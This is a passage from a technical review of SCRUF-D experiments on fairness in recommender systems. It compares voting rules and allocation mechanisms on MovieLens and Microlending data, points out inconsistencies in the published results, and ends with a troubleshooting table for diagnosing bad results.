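This is encouraging because it means agents with different ideas of fairness can work in one system. It is weaker evidence that rescoring is the best rule, because rescoring used a bonus that had worked well in earlier experiments, and a rule based on rankings has no such number to tune.

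The study gives a recommender weight of 0.6 for Borda but no separate figure for Copeland. Copeland's result can change completely depending on whether the recommender's weight is large enough to outvote the agents. Without the figure, a reader can't tell whether Copeland itself performed worse or just had an unsuitable weight.

### The journal article's experiments

Aird and colleagues varied the recommender's weight, λ, in their journal article. The agents' weights sum to 1 without the recommender, so the recommender's share of the total weight is λ/(1 + λ), not λ. For example, a λ of 0.6 gives it 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

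The results for Copeland and Ranked Pairs confirm this reading. When only one agent took part, each rule gave the same result at every λ below 1, because an agent with a weight of 1 won every disagreement. If the weight of 0.6 for Borda in the three-agent study follows the same convention, the agents had more than the 40% share of power they would have if the recommender held 60%. In that case, the loan in the earlier example would rise from 50th place to 19th instead of to about 30th.

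#### MovieLens

The MovieLens data contain about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 users. One agent promoted films with non-English scripts, with a target of 28%. The other promoted films with female writers and directors, with a target of 12%. For each combination, the researchers looked for the setting with the highest norm among those that lost no more than 5% of the recommender's accuracy. The last column below gives the norm recalculated with scores above 1 counted as 1.

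| Allocation and rule | nDCG | Non-English films | Films by women | Norm | Norm with capped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 0.0331 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Lottery, rescoring | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Weighted, rescoring | 0.0318 | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Weighted, Borda | 0.0318 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Weighted, Ranked Pairs | 0.0316 | 1.19 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
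| Weighted, Copeland | 0.0315 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Every combination in the table made the lists much fairer and only slightly less accurate. Rescoring with Lottery lost about 1% of the recommender's accuracy, and rescoring with Weighted lost about 4%. No rule brought films by women above 40% of their target.

Under Weighted allocation, rescoring scores well above Copeland on the published norm, 0.73 to 0.66. Most of that lead comes from showing more non-English films than the target. With capped scores, Copeland is slightly ahead. The capped figure is the better guide if the target represents what is fair, since a surplus for one group doesn't make up for a shortage for another.

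Three combinations missed the accuracy limit at every setting: Copeland with Lottery, Copeland with Least Fair, and Ranked Pairs with Lottery. Each lost about 10% in accuracy, and changing λ could not help because only one agent took part each time.

The article also compares SCRUF-D with two other methods. OFair builds a list one item at a time and treats each protected feature as a kind of diversity. It was less accurate (0.0261) and less fair (a norm of 0.51) than any combination in the table. Multi-FR, which processes all users in one batch, exceeded both fairness targets but had an nDCG of only 0.0076.

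#### Microlending

On Microlending, the recommender alone had an nDCG of 0.0074 and fairness scores of 0.66 and 0.04 for the two agents, which gives a norm of 0.25. (The published table swaps the values of this norm and the average.) Eleven of the twelve combinations raised both fairness scores to at least 0.99 and nDCG to between 0.0080 and 0.0090.

These results are less impressive than they look because the recommender was weak. If each lender had one hidden loan, an nDCG of 0.0074 would be equivalent to showing about one lender in 135 that loan in first place and never showing the others theirs. Multi-FR, which produces its own recommendations, scored 0.0262 on the same data. A fairness agent can easily improve such a poor list by accident, so the results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a site with a good recommender would lose by making its lists fairer.

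The dataset also reveals little difference between the rules. All four gave identical figures under Least Fair. Aird and colleagues suspect that the recommender returned few protected items, leaving little to rearrange. They also swapped the two targets used in 2023, setting them at 20% for large loans and 30% for under-funded countries, so the fairness scores in the two studies are not comparable.

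*Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* says the SCRUF-D work confirms that fairness and accuracy are in tension. This mostly fits the MovieLens results but not the Microlending results, though a stronger recommender might have shown the tension there too.

The exception among the twelve was Borda with Weighted allocation, where the agents' scores were only 0.65 and 0.51. In these experiments, Borda did less than the majority rules for the harder concern. Under Weighted allocation, it brought films by women to 36% of their target, compared with 39% for both majority rules, and the weaker Microlending agent to 51%, compared with 99%. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which proposes a job-matching system inspired by SCRUF-D, claims that majority-based rules favour the majority's choice, while Borda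 tends to favour niche objectives as well. The results above don't refute this claim, because the recommender's weight differed between runs, but a designer should test Borda before choosing it to protect a minority concern.

#### Simulated arrivals

The last experiment simulated 1,500 users arriving in three groups of 500, as in the second 2023 experiment, and used the Borda rule throughout. Aird and colleagues report that the three allocation mechanisms cut fairness regret at least tenfold compared with the recommender alone. Least Fair had the lowest regret but changed the recommender's lists the most.

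The article's overall scores seem inconsistent with a tenfold cut in regret. The second agent's score rose only from 0.13 to about 0.19. If regret used the same scale, an agent averaging 0.19 would still add about 0.8 in regret per user, so its regret could not have fallen by more than about a fifth. The two measures may use different scales, but the improvement needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

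### Fairness to individual items

The group measures above don't show whether one loan gets all the exposure that its group receives. *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice* (2025) added individual fairness and found, in several datasets, that a system can pursue both kinds of fairness at once. Individual fairness agreed with group fairness for some groups and conflicted with it for others.

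One possible reason is the size of the group's target. Suppose a site has 100 loans, four of them large, and fills 1,000 places on its lists. Equal exposure would give each loan 10 places. If the large loans now have 8 places in total, raising that to 40 helps the group and makes exposure more equal. Raising it to 200, to meet a 20% target, would also help the group but make exposure far less equal, because each large loan would get 50 places and each of the others about 8.

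The two concerns therefore agree until the group's share of recommendations matches its share of the catalogue, and conflict beyond that. The journal article's target was 20% for large loans, which made up only about 4% of the catalogue. A designer who adds an individual-fairness agent should check the group targets first, because a target so far above the group's share of the catalogue would make the two agents conflict.

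### Missing measurements

The 2023 and 2024 studies compare the results of voting rules but do not report how many profiles contained a cycle or were single-peaked. They therefore cannot show how well each rule handles a cycle, or whether cycles caused any of the differences between rules.

In both the 2023 study and the journal article, eight of the twelve combinations could not have produced cycles. These combinations used Least Fair or Lottery, which sent one agent to vote with the recommender. The agent and the recommender ranked the same items, and two such voters cannot produce a cycle, as the section on weights explained. Copeland and Ranked Pairs still gave different results under Least Fair on MovieLens, with an nDCG of 0.0298 and 0.0314. Since cycles cannot explain this difference, tie handling is the most likely explanation. Only the Weighted runs could test how the rules handle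 cycles, and they had just two agents.

Filling this gap would take little extra work. For each list, the system could record whether a cycle affects the positions the user sees, then report accuracy and fairness separately for lists with and without such a cycle. If the rules differ only on lists without one, something other than cycles must cause the difference, such as ties or weights.

The experiments also measure only exposure. A borrower benefits when someone funds the loan, and Aird and colleagues acknowledge that showing an item does not guarantee interest in it. A site should therefore track which loans are funded as well as which appear on lists.

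Independent evidence is also scarce, since the same research group ran all four studies. Forster and colleagues note that the field still lacks a systematic comparison of voting rules across domains and sets of stakeholders. *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations* describes the move from research datasets to large working systems as the harder test.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

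Some problems are easier to spot in the lists than in the summary scores. The table gives likely causes and a first check for each problem.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The output is identical to the recommender's list | The recommender outvotes the agents under a majority rule; the list has no protected items; every agent has met its target | Lower the recommender's weight and count the protected items |
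| Results change between runs on the same data | The rule breaks ties at random; a lottery picks the agents | Fix the allocation and repeat the vote on the same ballots |
| One agent never improves | The recommender returns too few of its items; the target is out of reach; the agent rarely gets a turn or has too little weight | Calculate the highest score the agent could reach, then count its turns |
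| The order of two items shifts when an unrelated item is added | The rule depends on the other items, as Borda, Ranked Pairs and Kemeny do; the system rescales scores for each list | Look for a cycle, and put all scores on one fixed scale |
| Different rules give identical results | There are too few protected items to rearrange; one voter outweighs all the others | Test on lists with more protected items and more agents |
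| Fairness and accuracy rise together | The recommender is weak | Repeat the test with a better recommender |

The Microlending run with Borda and Weighted allocation shows how to use the table. The first agent's score stayed at about 0.66, almost the same as without any agents. Ranked Pairs brought the same agent to its target with the same data and allocation mechanism, so the target was within reach and a shortage of protected items can't be the cause. The next step would be to examine how much weight the agent received for each user and how far Borda moved its loans.
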